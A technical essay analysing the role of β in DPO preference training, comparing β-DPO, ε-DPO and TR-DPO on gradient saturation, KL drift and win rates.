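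The different learning rates isolate the saturation effect of β. The learning rate times β is the same for both models, so their first steps are the same size, but they differ in how soon their updates fade. The smaller β gave more drift and, in this comparison, worse answers.

The losses end up close because the loss at the larger β falls faster at first and then slows down. Both margins initially grow at the same rate, so β · Δ grows twice as fast at β = 0.02 as at 0.01. After half an epoch, the loss was 0.566 at β = 0.02 and 0.573 at 0.01. But the larger β · Δ also makes the updates shrink sooner, which lets the loss at 0.01 catch up. When β · Δ is equal, the model with half the β has twice the margin. For small changes in the policy, KL grows roughly with the square of the log-ratios, so twice the margin could mean up to about four times the KL. From the first epoch on, the measured KL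 ratio was between 2.9 and 4.1.

The other comparisons have one run at each setting. The tenfold difference on HelpSteer3 is imprecise because the model with β = 0.1 was so close to the reference that its first KL estimate was negative. On Anthropic-HH, the losses ended close together but differed by up to 0.03 earlier in training. Kruzhilov points out that equal products of β and learning rate don't guarantee matching loss curves, because pairs in a batch affect each other and the gradient of the margin changes during training.

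Someone choosing β by validation loss would have had no reason to prefer either UltraFeedback model. This adds to Rafailov and colleagues' finding that the loss was a poor predictor of win rate, even among models of the same size.

### Dividing the loss by β

Kruzhilov proposes a rewritten loss, called centered softplus, that removes the factor β from the gradient:

loss = (1/β) · log[(1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2]

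This is the ordinary DPO loss divided by β, minus a constant, (log 2)/β, that makes the loss zero at the start. For a given positive β, neither change affects which policy minimizes the loss. The derivative with respect to the margin becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 whatever β is. With the same stopping rule as before, the margin is

Δ_stop = (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ)

For any τ below 1/2, this margin is inversely proportional to β, so it has no dead zone or peak. The learning rate then sets the size of the steps, and β only sets how soon they shrink.

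As β approaches zero, the rewritten loss approaches −Δ/2, which pushes every margin up at the same rate, however large it already is. The ordinary loss becomes a constant in that limit and provides no training signal. Kruzhilov tried β = 0 with an Adam-type optimizer, found it less stable than any positive value, and doesn't recommend it as a default.

With SGD, centered softplus should give the same updates as ordinary DPO if its learning rate is β times DPO's. Kruzhilov tested this on HelpSteer3 at β = 0.01, with eight seeds for each loss. The length-corrected win rates were 54.7% for ordinary DPO and 55.5% for centered softplus, a difference well within the noise (p = 0.63). On UltraFeedback, each centered softplus run also came within about a point of its ordinary DPO counterpart. These results support the predicted equivalence but don't favour either loss, and Kruzhilov does not claim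 that centered softplus produces better models than well-tuned DPO.

With Adam at the usual values of β, I expect the rewrite to change the logged loss much more than the model, because Adam already cancels a constant factor. Gradient clipping could still matter, because it shrinks any gradient above a fixed size. Dividing the loss by 0.1 makes every gradient ten times larger, so the same clipping limit would apply more often.

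The rewrite does make the logged loss more informative. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the ordinary training losses at β = 0.01 and 0.02 were nearly the same, while the rewritten losses ended at −17.5 and −9.0. But Kruzhilov's statement that the rewrite makes losses comparable across β is only approximately true. For the same margin of 100 nats on a pair, the rewritten loss is −38.0 at β = 0.01 and −28.3 at β = 0.02. The margins are safer to compare, and they are easy to get from the ordinary logs.

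### Why authors disagree about what a larger β does

The two effects of β on the gradient also help explain why the literature describes β in opposite ways. According to *TrueBrief* (2026), a paper on training small models to summarize faithfully, lower values give more aggressive updates and higher values more controlled ones. He and colleagues write that larger values enforce stronger updates, while smaller ones keep the policy closer to the reference. EasyDeL's documentation is closer to the second view. A reader of a DPO tutorial in the Substack newsletter cameronrwolfe quotes the tutorial's statement that a higher β makes the model update more aggressively, and asks in the comments whether the reverse is true.

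Each description is right about part of training. Differentiating β · σ(−βΔ) with respect to β shows that raising β strengthens the update on a pair while β · Δ is below about 1.28, and weakens it after that. β · Δ has this same value at the peak of the stopping margin, where the model's implicit rewards give the preferred response a 78% chance of winning. A larger β therefore produces larger updates on pairs the model has yet to learn, but the updates shrink sooner as it learns them.

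Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe the same pattern in SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. There, a larger β strengthens the gradient on pairs the model ranks against their labels and suppresses it on pairs that are already well separated. The pairs ranked against their labels probably include many mislabelled ones, because a model that has learned the right preference will rank those the other way. This fits a warning in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, that a large β can make updates more sensitive to noisy labels.

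*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches a similar division by a different route. For the special case in which the rejected responses come from the current policy, it approximates the gradient by two terms, one proportional to β that raises the probability of the preferred responses and one proportional to β² that reduces the KL from the reference. Doubling β doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so the updates get larger and the pull towards the reference gets stronger relative to the first term. If an optimizer such as Adam cancels one factor of β, the first term no longer depends on β and the second is proportional to it, which matches the usual description of β as restraining drift.

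The usual description, that a larger β means less drift, is more accurate for the final amount of drift at ordinary values of β. He et al. use values between 0.03 and 0.3 and claim that smaller values keep the policy closer to the reference. That claim would have been wrong in Kruzhilov's sweep, where KL fell from 0.13 nats per token at β = 0.04 to 0.01 at β = 0.3. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a way of weighting individual tokens in the loss, also treats a small β as the aggressive setting. It reports that standard DPO did best near β = 0.02 and got worse quickly under more aggressive optimization.

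Some of the confusion comes only from notation. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), β multiplies the reward in the formula for the optimal policy, whereas DPO's β divides it. The paper's proof that KL never falls as its β rises therefore agrees with the usual description of DPO's β, in which a higher value means less drift. The proof applies to the exact optimum, so it doesn't conflict with a peak in drift that arises because training doesn't reach that optimum.

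Kruzhilov also interprets the saturation effect statistically. Let λ be the weight on the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, and suppose labellers prefer y_w with probability σ((r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/s), where a larger s means noisier labels. Repeating the DPO derivation gives β = λ/s. The usual version sets s = 1, so β = λ. In general, the preference data can't separate λ from s, so β = 0.1 could mean λ = 0.1 with s = 1 or λ = 0.2 with s = 2.

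All of this assumes that β stays the same throughout a run. Adam rescales only the combined gradient of each batch, and it divides by an average over many past steps. If β varies between batches or pairs, as in some adaptive schemes, Adam can't fully cancel the differences in scale. A batch or pair with a larger β can then have more influence on the model simply because its gradient is larger.

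## β-DPO, which sets β for each batch

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) is an early and widely cited scheme for changing β during training. It recalculates β for every batch of preference pairs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) restates its rule, and later adaptive methods use it as a baseline. The rule doesn't use KL, and its effect on drift is hard to predict, although *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* classes it as a way of relaxing the KL penalty.

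### Close pairs and distant pairs

The idea came from an experiment on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. Wu and colleagues call the original pairs "low gap" because the two responses are usually similar. To make a "high gap" version, they kept each preferred response and replaced the rejected one with text from a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B model. A third dataset mixed the two kinds equally. They trained Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch at several fixed values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the preferred responses in the test data.

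A small β worked better on low-gap pairs, where the 1.4B model's win rate fell from 42% to 33% as β rose from 0.1 to 0.5. On high-gap pairs, raising β improved the win rate, and the pattern on mixed data was less regular. Wu and colleagues suggest that low-gap pairs carry more information and so justify larger updates, and that a small β on high-gap pairs leads to overfitting.

A related reason comes from DPO's theory, in which clear-cut pairs need larger margins than close ones at the same β. If 99% of labellers agree on a pair, its optimal margin is 46 nats at β = 0.1. Raising β to 0.46 would cut that margin to 10 nats, the same as for a pair with 73% agreement at β = 0.1.

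The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the quality gap, though, because the new rejected responses also came from a different source. They probably resembled the reference model's own output more closely than the originals did. Training against them lowers the probability of text that the model would often write, which could itself change the best β. Nobody judged the new pairs, so some of the replacements may have been as good as the preferred responses.

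### The rule

β-DPO estimates the gap of each pair from the model in training. For pair i, the estimate is the implicit reward gap

M_i = β0 · Δ_i

where β0 is a fixed base value, usually 0.1, and Δ_i is the pair's current margin. The rule then sets one β for the whole batch:

β = [1 + α · (mean M − M0)] · β0

M0 is a running average of the gap over earlier batches, and α controls how strongly β responds. If α is 0, the rule reduces to DPO with β fixed at β0. After each batch, the running average moves a little towards the latest mean:

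M0 ← m · M0 + (1 − m) · mean M

The momentum m is 0.9 by default, so each batch contributes a tenth of the new average. These calculations add almost no compute because the DPO loss already requires every margin.

Suppose β0 = 0.1, α = 0.6 and M0 starts at 0.4. Two successive batches have mean gaps of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Batch | Mean M | M0 before | β | M0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.450 |
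| Second | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.079 | 0.415 |

The first batch has a larger gap than usual and gets a larger β. The second has a smaller gap, and its β is lower than it would have been if the first batch hadn't raised the average. The paper's pseudocode updates M0 before calculating β, which gives 0.127 and 0.081 instead. That order shrinks every deviation from the average by a tenth, the same effect as lowering α from 0.6 to 0.54.

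β-DPO also filters each batch. Pairs with an extremely large M probably have little left to teach the model, and those with a very negative M may have the wrong label. The method gives each pair a weight from a normal curve centred on M0, with a standard deviation σ that it tracks in the same way as M0. Relative to a pair at the centre, the weight is 0.61 at one standard deviation, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. It then draws 80% of the batch at random according to these weights, or about 51 pairs out of 64, and trains only on those. Outliers still influence M0 and σ, because the pseudocode updates both before it filters.

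### Why Wu and colleagues rejected a β for each pair

If the best β depends on the pair, the obvious approach is to put each pair's own M_i into the rule in place of the batch mean. Wu and colleagues tried this on mixtures of low-gap and high-gap pairs and found that it made training unstable. The win rates, in percent, were:

| Method | 10% high-gap pairs | 40% high-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.2 | 29.2 |
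| β set for each pair | 49.2 | 16.8 |
| β set for each batch | 57.7 | 34.9 |

The per-pair rule also spread the values of M more widely. Wu and colleagues attribute this to extreme values of β, which make the model learn some pairs much faster than others. The gradient of the loss shows how that can happen. Its weight on a pair is β · σ(−βΔ), and with the settings of the worked example it would be:

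| M of the pair | β under the per-pair rule | Weight under that rule | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.076 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to the pair that the model gets wrong. The per-pair rule gives it almost none, so that pair falls further behind the others. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation* similarly criticises β-DPO for giving little weight to the pairs that confuse the model. When M is below about −1.27, the formula gives a negative β, which reverses the loss and trains the model to favour the rejected response.

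A per-pair β can make results worse even without this feedback from the policy. Wu and colleagues also calculated M from the scores of separate reward models, which don't change as the policy trains. They trained Llama 3 8B with SimPO, the variant of DPO without a reference model. With one reward model, ArmoRM, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 53.7% with a fixed β, 49.1% with a β for each pair and 54.9% with a β for each batch. A second reward model, PairRM, gave the same order with smaller differences.

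### Win rates and ablations

On the ordinary Anthropic-HH data, β-DPO beat DPO at all three model sizes:

| Model | DPO, % | DPO with changing β, % | β-DPO (changing β and filter), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 26.2 | 27.2 | 30.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.8 | 43.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.5 | 55.2 | 57.1 |

The paper describes these as improvements of more than 10%, which is correct in relative terms. The absolute gains are between 4.0 and 5.9 percentage points.

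The filter accounts for much of the improvement in the smaller models. With β fixed at 0.1, the filter alone raised the win rate to 29.0% for the 410M model and 53.4% for the 2.8B model. If we average over the order in which the filter and the changing β are added, the changing β contributed 1.1 of the 4.0 points at 410M and 3.7 of the 5.6 points at 2.8B. At 1.4B, the changing β used alone added only 0.7 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models need more help from filtering, while larger ones have the capacity to benefit from a better β. They may be right, but the table gives no standard errors, and differences of one to four points could easily be noise if the test used only a few hundred prompts.

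The results with different sampling temperatures are more striking. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, while at temperature 1 it samples from its actual distribution. β-DPO scored higher than DPO on dialogues at every temperature tested, and on Reddit summaries it was the only method whose win rate stayed above 50%. Wu and colleagues report that as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, DPO's win rate dropped to 25% while β-DPO still won 54%. A gap that large is unlikely to be noise. It suggests that the β-DPO policy put less probability on poor responses, but we can't tell from it which policy was closer to the reference. A policy can become more reliable at temperature 1 by concentrating on a few good answers, which would increase its KL.

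On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral 7B Instruct and from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The Mistral gain depends on a weak baseline. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation* cites a win rate of 26.8% that SimPO's developers got with ordinary DPO in their version of this setup, which is higher than both of Wu and colleagues' Mistral results. For Llama, the two DPO baselines agree to within 0.2 points.

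All of these comparisons would be more convincing if the fixed β had been tuned. The Pythia comparison used the default of 0.1, even though Wu and colleagues had shown that the best β depends on the data and that a larger β helps on high-gap pairs. When high-gap pairs made up 40% of the data, a larger fixed β might have recovered as much of the lost win rate as the batch rule did.

Wu and colleagues also varied the settings of the method:

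- A changing β did better than a fixed one across the values of α that they tried, from 0.2 to 2. The win rate usually peaked with α between 0.6 and 1.
- The 2.8B model did best when the filter removed 30% of each batch, and the 410M model when it removed 50%. Both are well above the default of 20%.
- Adding the changing β also improved three other preference-training methods, including IPO.

One ablation held M0 constant instead of using the running average. Win rates for the 2.8B model ranged from about 53% to 57% as M0 went from 0 to 10, with no steady trend, compared with 57.1% for the running average. The win rate of almost 57% at M0 = 10 is odd because every margin is zero at the start of training. With α = 0.6, the formula then gives a β of −0.5, which should have trained the model to prefer the rejected responses. Presumably the code enforced a minimum β, or these runs used a much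 smaller α. If a minimum applied for most of the run, the model was in effect trained at a small fixed β and did about as well as with full β-DPO.

### What M measures

M measures how far the model has moved in favour of the preferred response, although it is meant to measure the quality of the pair. At the start of training, it is zero for every pair, whatever the pair's quality. Later, a low M can mean that the two responses are equally good, that the label is wrong, or that the model hasn't learned the pair yet. These cases call for different treatment but can't be told apart from M alone.

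In their filtering experiments, Wu and colleagues ranked the pairs in each batch by gradient size and tried removing 20% of them from the top, 20% from the bottom, or 10% from each end. Removing the largest gradients worked best. Those gradients come from pairs with a low or negative M, which Wu and colleagues consider especially likely to have flipped labels. The difficulty is that the batch rule lowers β when the average M is low, on the grounds that close pairs are informative and deserve more assertive updates.

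### Whether the rule controls drift

The rule doesn't measure KL or set a target for it. Margins tend to grow as the policy moves away from the reference, so M might have served as a rough signal of drift, but the rule removes most of that signal by subtracting a running average of M.

For example, suppose the mean M rises steadily from 0 to 2 during an epoch of about 2,650 batches, so the average margin reaches 20 nats. With a momentum of 0.9, M0 lags behind M by ten times the increase per batch, or about 0.0075. At α = 0.6, this lag raises β by less than half a percent. If the margins grew ten times as far, β would still be only about 5% above its base value. The rule therefore responds when a batch differs from recent ones, but hardly at all to how far the policy has moved. If M0 were constant, β would rise with the margins.

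Changing β from batch to batch doesn't restrain the policy as intended either. Wu and colleagues raise β on high-gap batches to make the updates more cautious. Keeping β high for a whole run does limit drift, because the updates fade at smaller margins. But a β that lasts for one batch changes only how much weight each pair gets in that update, and in a one-epoch run the model never sees those pairs again. As the SGD sweep showed, raising β strengthens the update on a pair until β · Δ reaches about 1.28.

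Both batches in the worked example are below that point. If every pair in the first batch had the mean gap of 0.9, raising β from 0.1 to 0.13 would increase the gradient weight from 0.029 to 0.031, making the update 7% larger even though the change is meant to make it more cautious. In the second batch, lowering β to 0.079 is meant to make the update more assertive, but it would reduce the weight from 0.048 to 0.038, or 20%. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, would dampen these differences without removing them.

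This may still help the model, because the rule gives less weight to batches with a low average M, which will tend to contain more mislabelled pairs. This explanation would fit the success of removing the largest gradients. If it is right, β-DPO would mainly protect against bad labels, with no clear effect on drift.

KL measurements would settle much of this, but Wu and colleagues report only win rates and a few distributions of M, and M covers just the responses in the dataset. Two later papers don't measure β-DPO's KL either. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation* plots performance against KL for several methods but leaves out β-DPO. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, compares β-DPO with a rule that, unlike β-DPO, has a KL target, but only by win rate.

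### The micro-batch objection

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation* also objects that β-DPO depends strongly on the micro-batch size. When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, training software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. For ordinary DPO, the split makes no difference beyond rounding. But in β-DPO, if the code averages M within each micro-batch, each micro-batch gets its own β.

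The paper states this objection without an experiment, but simple statistics show how large the effect could be. Suppose M has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, α is 0.6, and M0 equals the true average. The mean of n randomly chosen pairs then has a standard deviation of 1/√n, and β varies in proportion:

| Pairs averaged | Standard deviation of β, as a share of β0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 30% |
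| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 7.5% |

The same α therefore gives a nearly constant β on a machine that handles 64 pairs at once and a very unsteady β on one that handles four. The running average M0 also changes faster if the code updates it after every micro-batch. With a batch split into 16 micro-batches, each training step replaces about four-fifths of the old average instead of a tenth.

Averaging over more pairs makes β steadier, but it also means the rule adapts β less to the data. In shuffled data, large batches contain similar mixtures of close and distant pairs, so their β values will be similar too. A variation of 7.5% is much smaller than the fivefold range of β in the experiment that motivated the method.

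An implementation could avoid the dependence on micro-batches by collecting M from the whole batch before computing β. When the micro-batches run one after another on the same GPU, this would require an extra pass through the model, which would weaken the claim that the method needs no extra computation. Wu and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the objection. They used batches of 64 pairs, or 128 for the smallest model, and didn't test the effect of batch size separately. The closest they came was in runs that set β for each pair, as the rule would with micro-batches of one. With 40% high-gap pairs, those runs had a win rate of 16.8%, less than half that of the batch rule.

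## ε-DPO and TR-DPO compared at equal drift

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sangkyu Lee, Janghoon Han and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) raises the micro-batch objection to β-DPO and proposes its own rule, ε-DPO. ε-DPO sets β separately for each pair, as Wu and colleagues had tried to do, but changes it by only about 1% at a time. The paper's comparison of win rate and KL also includes TR-DPO, which keeps β fixed and updates the reference policy instead.

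### One update of ε-DPO

The rule works with the log-ratio of the two responses under the current policy, log[π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)]. The margin Δ is this number minus the same log-ratio under the reference. For each batch, ε-DPO goes through four steps:

1. Take a slightly smaller and a slightly larger coefficient, β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε).
2. Estimate what each pair's log-ratio would be if the model had been trained with each of them.
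3. If the log-ratio falls steadily from the smaller β to the larger, use the smaller β for that pair. If it rises steadily, use the larger one. Otherwise keep the current β.
4. Update the model with these values, then make their average the shared β for the next batch.

With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two neighbouring values are 0.0990 and 0.1010. Three invented pairs show the possible outcomes:

| Pair | Margin Δ | Log-ratio at β = 0.0990 | At 0.1 | At 0.1010 | β for this pair |
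|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15.18 | 15.00 | 14.82 | 0.0990 |
| 2 | 3 | 12.96 | 13.00 | 13.04 | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.999 | 8.000 | 7.999 | 0.1 |

If a batch of 128 has 64 pairs like pair 1, 32 like pair 2 and 32 like pair 3, the average is 0.09976. The next batch starts from this average, with neighbouring values of 0.0988 and 0.1008.

Changing β for a single pair hardly affects that pair's own update. The gradient weight β · σ(−βΔ) grows by about 0.8% for both pair 1 and pair 2. The shared β can change much more because its changes compound. An epoch of 60,000 pairs has about 470 batches of 128, and the same mixture in every batch would lower β to 0.032 by the end of the epoch. So ε-DPO acts mainly as a schedule for one shared β, although Lee and colleagues stress per-pair control. This may be why it avoids the instability that Wu and colleagues saw with their much larger per-pair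 changes.

Step 3 works with micro-batches because each pair's β depends only on that pair. The method also adds almost no computation, because DPO already runs both models on every response. A common way to save memory in ordinary DPO is to store a single reference log-probability per response and then discard the reference model. This is harder with ε-DPO, which needs the reference model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every token. Lee and colleagues mention storing these logits as a theoretical option. For Llama 3, with about 128,000 possible tokens, that would take around 128 megabytes for a 500-token response at 16-bit precision, or 15 terabytes for 60,000 pairs.

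### Changing β after training

Training two more models for every batch would make step 2 impractical, so ε-DPO uses a result from *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024). In that paper, Liu, Guo and colleagues wanted to try different values of β without retraining.

They start from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and normalizes. Replacing β with β/λ raises that factor to the power λ. The factor is also proportional to π_β / π_ref, where π_β is the optimal policy for β, so the reward drops out:

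π_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^λ

This is exact for whole responses, as long as π_β is the optimum. In the two-response example at the start, the optimal policy at β = 1 favours the better response by 2.72 to 1. Raising those odds to the tenth power gives about 22,000 to 1, which are the optimal policy's odds at β = 0.1.

For a language model, nobody can compute the normalizer over all possible texts. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore apply the same formula to each next token and normalize over the vocabulary. This is the same as mixing the logits:

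next-token probabilities = softmax[λ · f + (1 − λ) · f_ref]

where f and f_ref are the logits of the trained and reference models. At λ = 0 this is the reference, and at λ = 1 the trained model. Above 1 it extrapolates past the trained model, which imitates a smaller β.

Mixing logits token by token only approximates the exact formula. Suppose a text has two tokens, A or B and then c or d, and the reference makes all four texts equally likely. The trained policy makes Ac nine times as likely as each of the others. At λ = 2, the exact formula gives Ac a probability of 81/84, or 96.4%, but mixing the logits gives 95.0%. The error comes from the first token. The exact formula squares the odds between whole texts, which makes the odds of A over B 41 to 1. Mixing squares the policy's first-token odds of 5 to 1, which gives only 25 to 1.

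Liu, Guo and colleagues report that mixed models behave very much like retrained ones. As an illustration, they asked versions of Zephyr 7B how to make a fake credit card. The reference model gave instructions, and the trained model advised against it. At λ = 10, the mixed model refused more firmly, but words ran together and the text began to lose coherence. Mixing doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so they suggest using it to find promising values of β and then retraining only at those.

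### What the test in step 3 measures

ε-DPO uses λ = 1.01 for the smaller β and 0.99 for the larger one. With the exact formula, the test would be almost trivial. The normalizer cancels from the log-ratio of two responses, so the log-ratio at β/λ is the reference's log-ratio plus λ · Δ. A smaller β therefore increases it whenever Δ is positive and decreases it whenever Δ is negative. ε-DPO would simply lower β for pairs with a positive margin and raise it for the rest.

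Normalizing at every token changes this. Differentiating the log-ratio with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives

Δ − (K_w − K_l)

K_w is the KL divergence between the current model's next-token distribution and the reference's, summed over the positions in the preferred response. K_l is the same sum for the rejected response. Apart from near-ties, ε-DPO lowers β for a pair when Δ is greater than K_w − K_l and raises it when Δ is smaller. Pair 1 in the table has a margin of 20. If K_w − K_l is 2, the slope is 20 − 2 = 18, and a 1% change in λ moves the log-ratio by 0.18.

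The inequality agrees with what Lee and colleagues observed in models trained with DPO on Anthropic-HH, where pairs for which the test would raise β had smaller margins on average. They prefer raising β for these pairs to β-DPO's opposite rule, because a larger β gives more weight to pairs whose two responses the model still does not clearly separate.

However, K_w and K_l also grow with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a preferred response 200 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 20 nats to K_w − K_l, so ε-DPO may raise β for that pair even if the model has learned it well. All four example pairs in the paper fit this pattern. The test raises β in the two where the preferred response is longer and lowers it in the two where it is shorter. Four pairs chosen for their extreme margins are weak evidence, but the pattern would be easy to check on a whole dataset.

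The argument also relies too heavily on one of these examples. An annotator preferred a short reply with links about the singer Bessie Smith to a long biographical answer, and Lee and colleagues regard the label as close to flipped. The printed margin is 88.0. They argue that β-DPO would raise β here and amplify a noisy gradient. But even if 88.0 is Δ rather than β · Δ, at β = 0.1 the pair's gradient weight is already about 0.000015, compared with 0.05 at the start of training. The margin is far past the point where a larger β strengthens the update, so raising β would shrink the weight further.

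### A half-trained policy is not the optimum

ε-DPO treats the current policy as the optimum for the current β. At the start of training this is clearly wrong, because the policy is still the reference. All three log-ratios are then equal, and β stays where it is. The assumption is doubtful later too. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs on Reddit summaries, KL was still rising after a full epoch, and a pair whose labels all agree has no finite optimal margin.

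Early in training, mixing the logits probably exaggerates the effect of β. Two runs with the AdamW optimizer at β = 0.1 and β = 0.099 would be nearly identical after a few dozen steps, because σ(−βΔ) would still be close to one half in both. The exact mixing formula, however, gives margins that already differ by 1%. At that stage, how far the policy has moved depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps, and very little on β.

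Lee and colleagues partly concede this. Runs with a larger ε tended to score lower at first, and they suspect that the early policy is too far from the optimum to give a reliable estimate. According to a third-party summary of the published version of *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation*, the largest usable ε settles near 0.008 after about a fifth of an epoch, close to the 0.01 Lee and colleagues chose.

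The rule may still be useful, because it needs only the direction of the change. Even if the policy is not optimal, the test shows whether moving it slightly further from the reference, in the direction it has already taken, would separate the pair better. But this result applies to the current policy, and retraining with a smaller β may have a different effect.

### TR-DPO moves the reference

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, change the other half of the KL penalty. Their method, TR-DPO (TR stands for trust region), updates the reference policy during training in one of two ways:

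- The soft update follows every training step and replaces the reference's parameters with α times the current policy's plus 1 − α times the old reference's.
- The periodic update, which they call hard, copies the current policy into the reference every τ steps.

Gorbatovski and colleagues base their argument on the curvature of the loss, which vanishes as β · Δ grows and σ(−βΔ) approaches zero. The factor σ(−βΔ) · (1 − σ(−βΔ)) in the second derivative falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.045 at β · Δ = 3 and 0.007 at 5. They suggest that the model may then be unable to reverse a fall in the probabilities of the recorded responses, so that probability keeps moving to other responses. Resetting the reference brings every margin back to zero and restores the curvature.

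This explanation is incomplete. The gradient vanishes along with the curvature, so a pair in the flat region stops contributing to the model's updates. And since the loss depends only on the margin, a reset adds nothing that would specifically raise the probability of the preferred response. It restarts the same updates that were running when the probabilities fell.

The TR-DPO paper's small experiment supports the method better than its argument does. It repeats Rafailov and colleagues' tree problem with 100 random seeds, a great improvement on the few noisy runs in the original. DPO again moved some probability to sequences outside the preference pair, while both forms of TR-DPO lowered the probability of those sequences and raised that of the preferred sequence.

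It is much easier to see why a moving reference permits more drift from the original model. Suppose training reaches the optimum between resets. Each phase multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k phases the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference. This is exactly the optimum of ordinary DPO with β/k. A pair with 75% agreement has an optimal margin of 11 nats at β = 0.1. After five phases, its margin relative to the original model would be 55 nats, the same as with β = 0.02 and a fixed reference. Real phases are too short to reach the optimum, but the direction is the same: β limits movement from the latest reference, and nothing limits the sum of the movements except the end of training.

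The soft update loosens the constraint even more. With α = 0.6 and a steadily moving policy, the reference is only 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.7 training steps behind when the loss is computed. The margin Δ over so short a lag is tiny, so σ(−βΔ) stays near one half at any ordinary β. Adam and similar optimizers cancel the constant factor in front of the gradient, so with them β should have very little influence on drift.

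Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO directly with DPO on 500 test prompts, using Pythia models, β = 0.05 and GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives TR-DPO's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Anthropic-HH, soft | Anthropic-HH, periodic | Reddit summaries, soft | Reddit summaries, periodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
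| Pythia 12B | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |

TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons. Each difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so only the ten-point gain is clearly larger than the noise. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that α = 0.6 and τ = 512 both passed a significance test for the 2.8B model on both datasets. That is hard to reconcile with the +3.0 difference, which comes from 199 wins and 184 losses.

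The results on Llama 3 8B are much stronger. Starting from a base model fine-tuned on chat data, DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for the soft update (α = 0.8) and 27.7% for the periodic update (τ = 32).

### Why equal KL is a better comparison than equal β

In the runs with a base model, TR-DPO may have done better because it drifted further. If ordinary DPO at the chosen β drifts less than is best for it, a method that drifts more can beat it, including DPO with a smaller β. In the worked curve for the Reddit summaries, increasing drift from 4 to 16 nats adds about 3 points of win rate with no change of method.

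Giving every method the same β doesn't prevent this. For DPO, β = 0.05 describes the whole run. For ε-DPO it is only the starting value, and for TR-DPO it applies to a reference that keeps moving. A fairer test trains each method at several values of β, measures every model's KL from the original reference, and plots quality against KL. If one method's curve lies above another's, it gets more quality from the same drift. (Researchers often call the upper edge of such a plot a Pareto frontier.)

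If all runs reached the exact optimum, the curves would coincide. TR-DPO after k phases would be equivalent to DPO with β/k, and ε-DPO would be very close to DPO with its final β, since the β values for individual pairs differ by only 1%. Any gap between the curves therefore has to come from the training path, such as which pairs get the most weight during training or how much probability shifts to responses outside the data.

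Lee and colleagues made this comparison on Anthropic-HH with Gemma 2 2B. They fine-tuned it on the preferred responses to get the original reference model, then trained it separately with DPO, ε-DPO and both forms of TR-DPO for one epoch at β = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. All runs used AdamW, 128 pairs per step and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with ε = 0.01 for ε-DPO and α = 0.6 or τ = 128 for TR-DPO. To measure quality, they sampled answers at temperature 1 and used PairRM, a small ranking model, to compare them with the preferred responses in the test data.

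They present the results as a chart without printed values, so only the order of the methods is clear:

- Both forms of TR-DPO drifted further than DPO and ε-DPO.
- At the same KL, neither form of TR-DPO matched ε-DPO's win rate.
- ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's best.

Gorbatovski and colleagues had found results more favourable to TR-DPO. They also used Anthropic-HH, but with Pythia 2.8B, and had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. As KL grew, DPO's scores began to fall earlier, while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak. They conclude that lowering β in ordinary DPO isn't enough to match TR-DPO's results.

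The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because TR-DPO could score above DPO and below ε-DPO. The studies also differed in almost every other respect. GPT-4 scored responses to only 150 prompts, chosen for their provocative content, while PairRM judged ordinary dialogues. Lee and colleagues reset the reference every 128 steps, although Gorbatovski and colleagues had found that the benefits grew as τ rose from 64 to 512. The same τ also gives more resets in a longer run.

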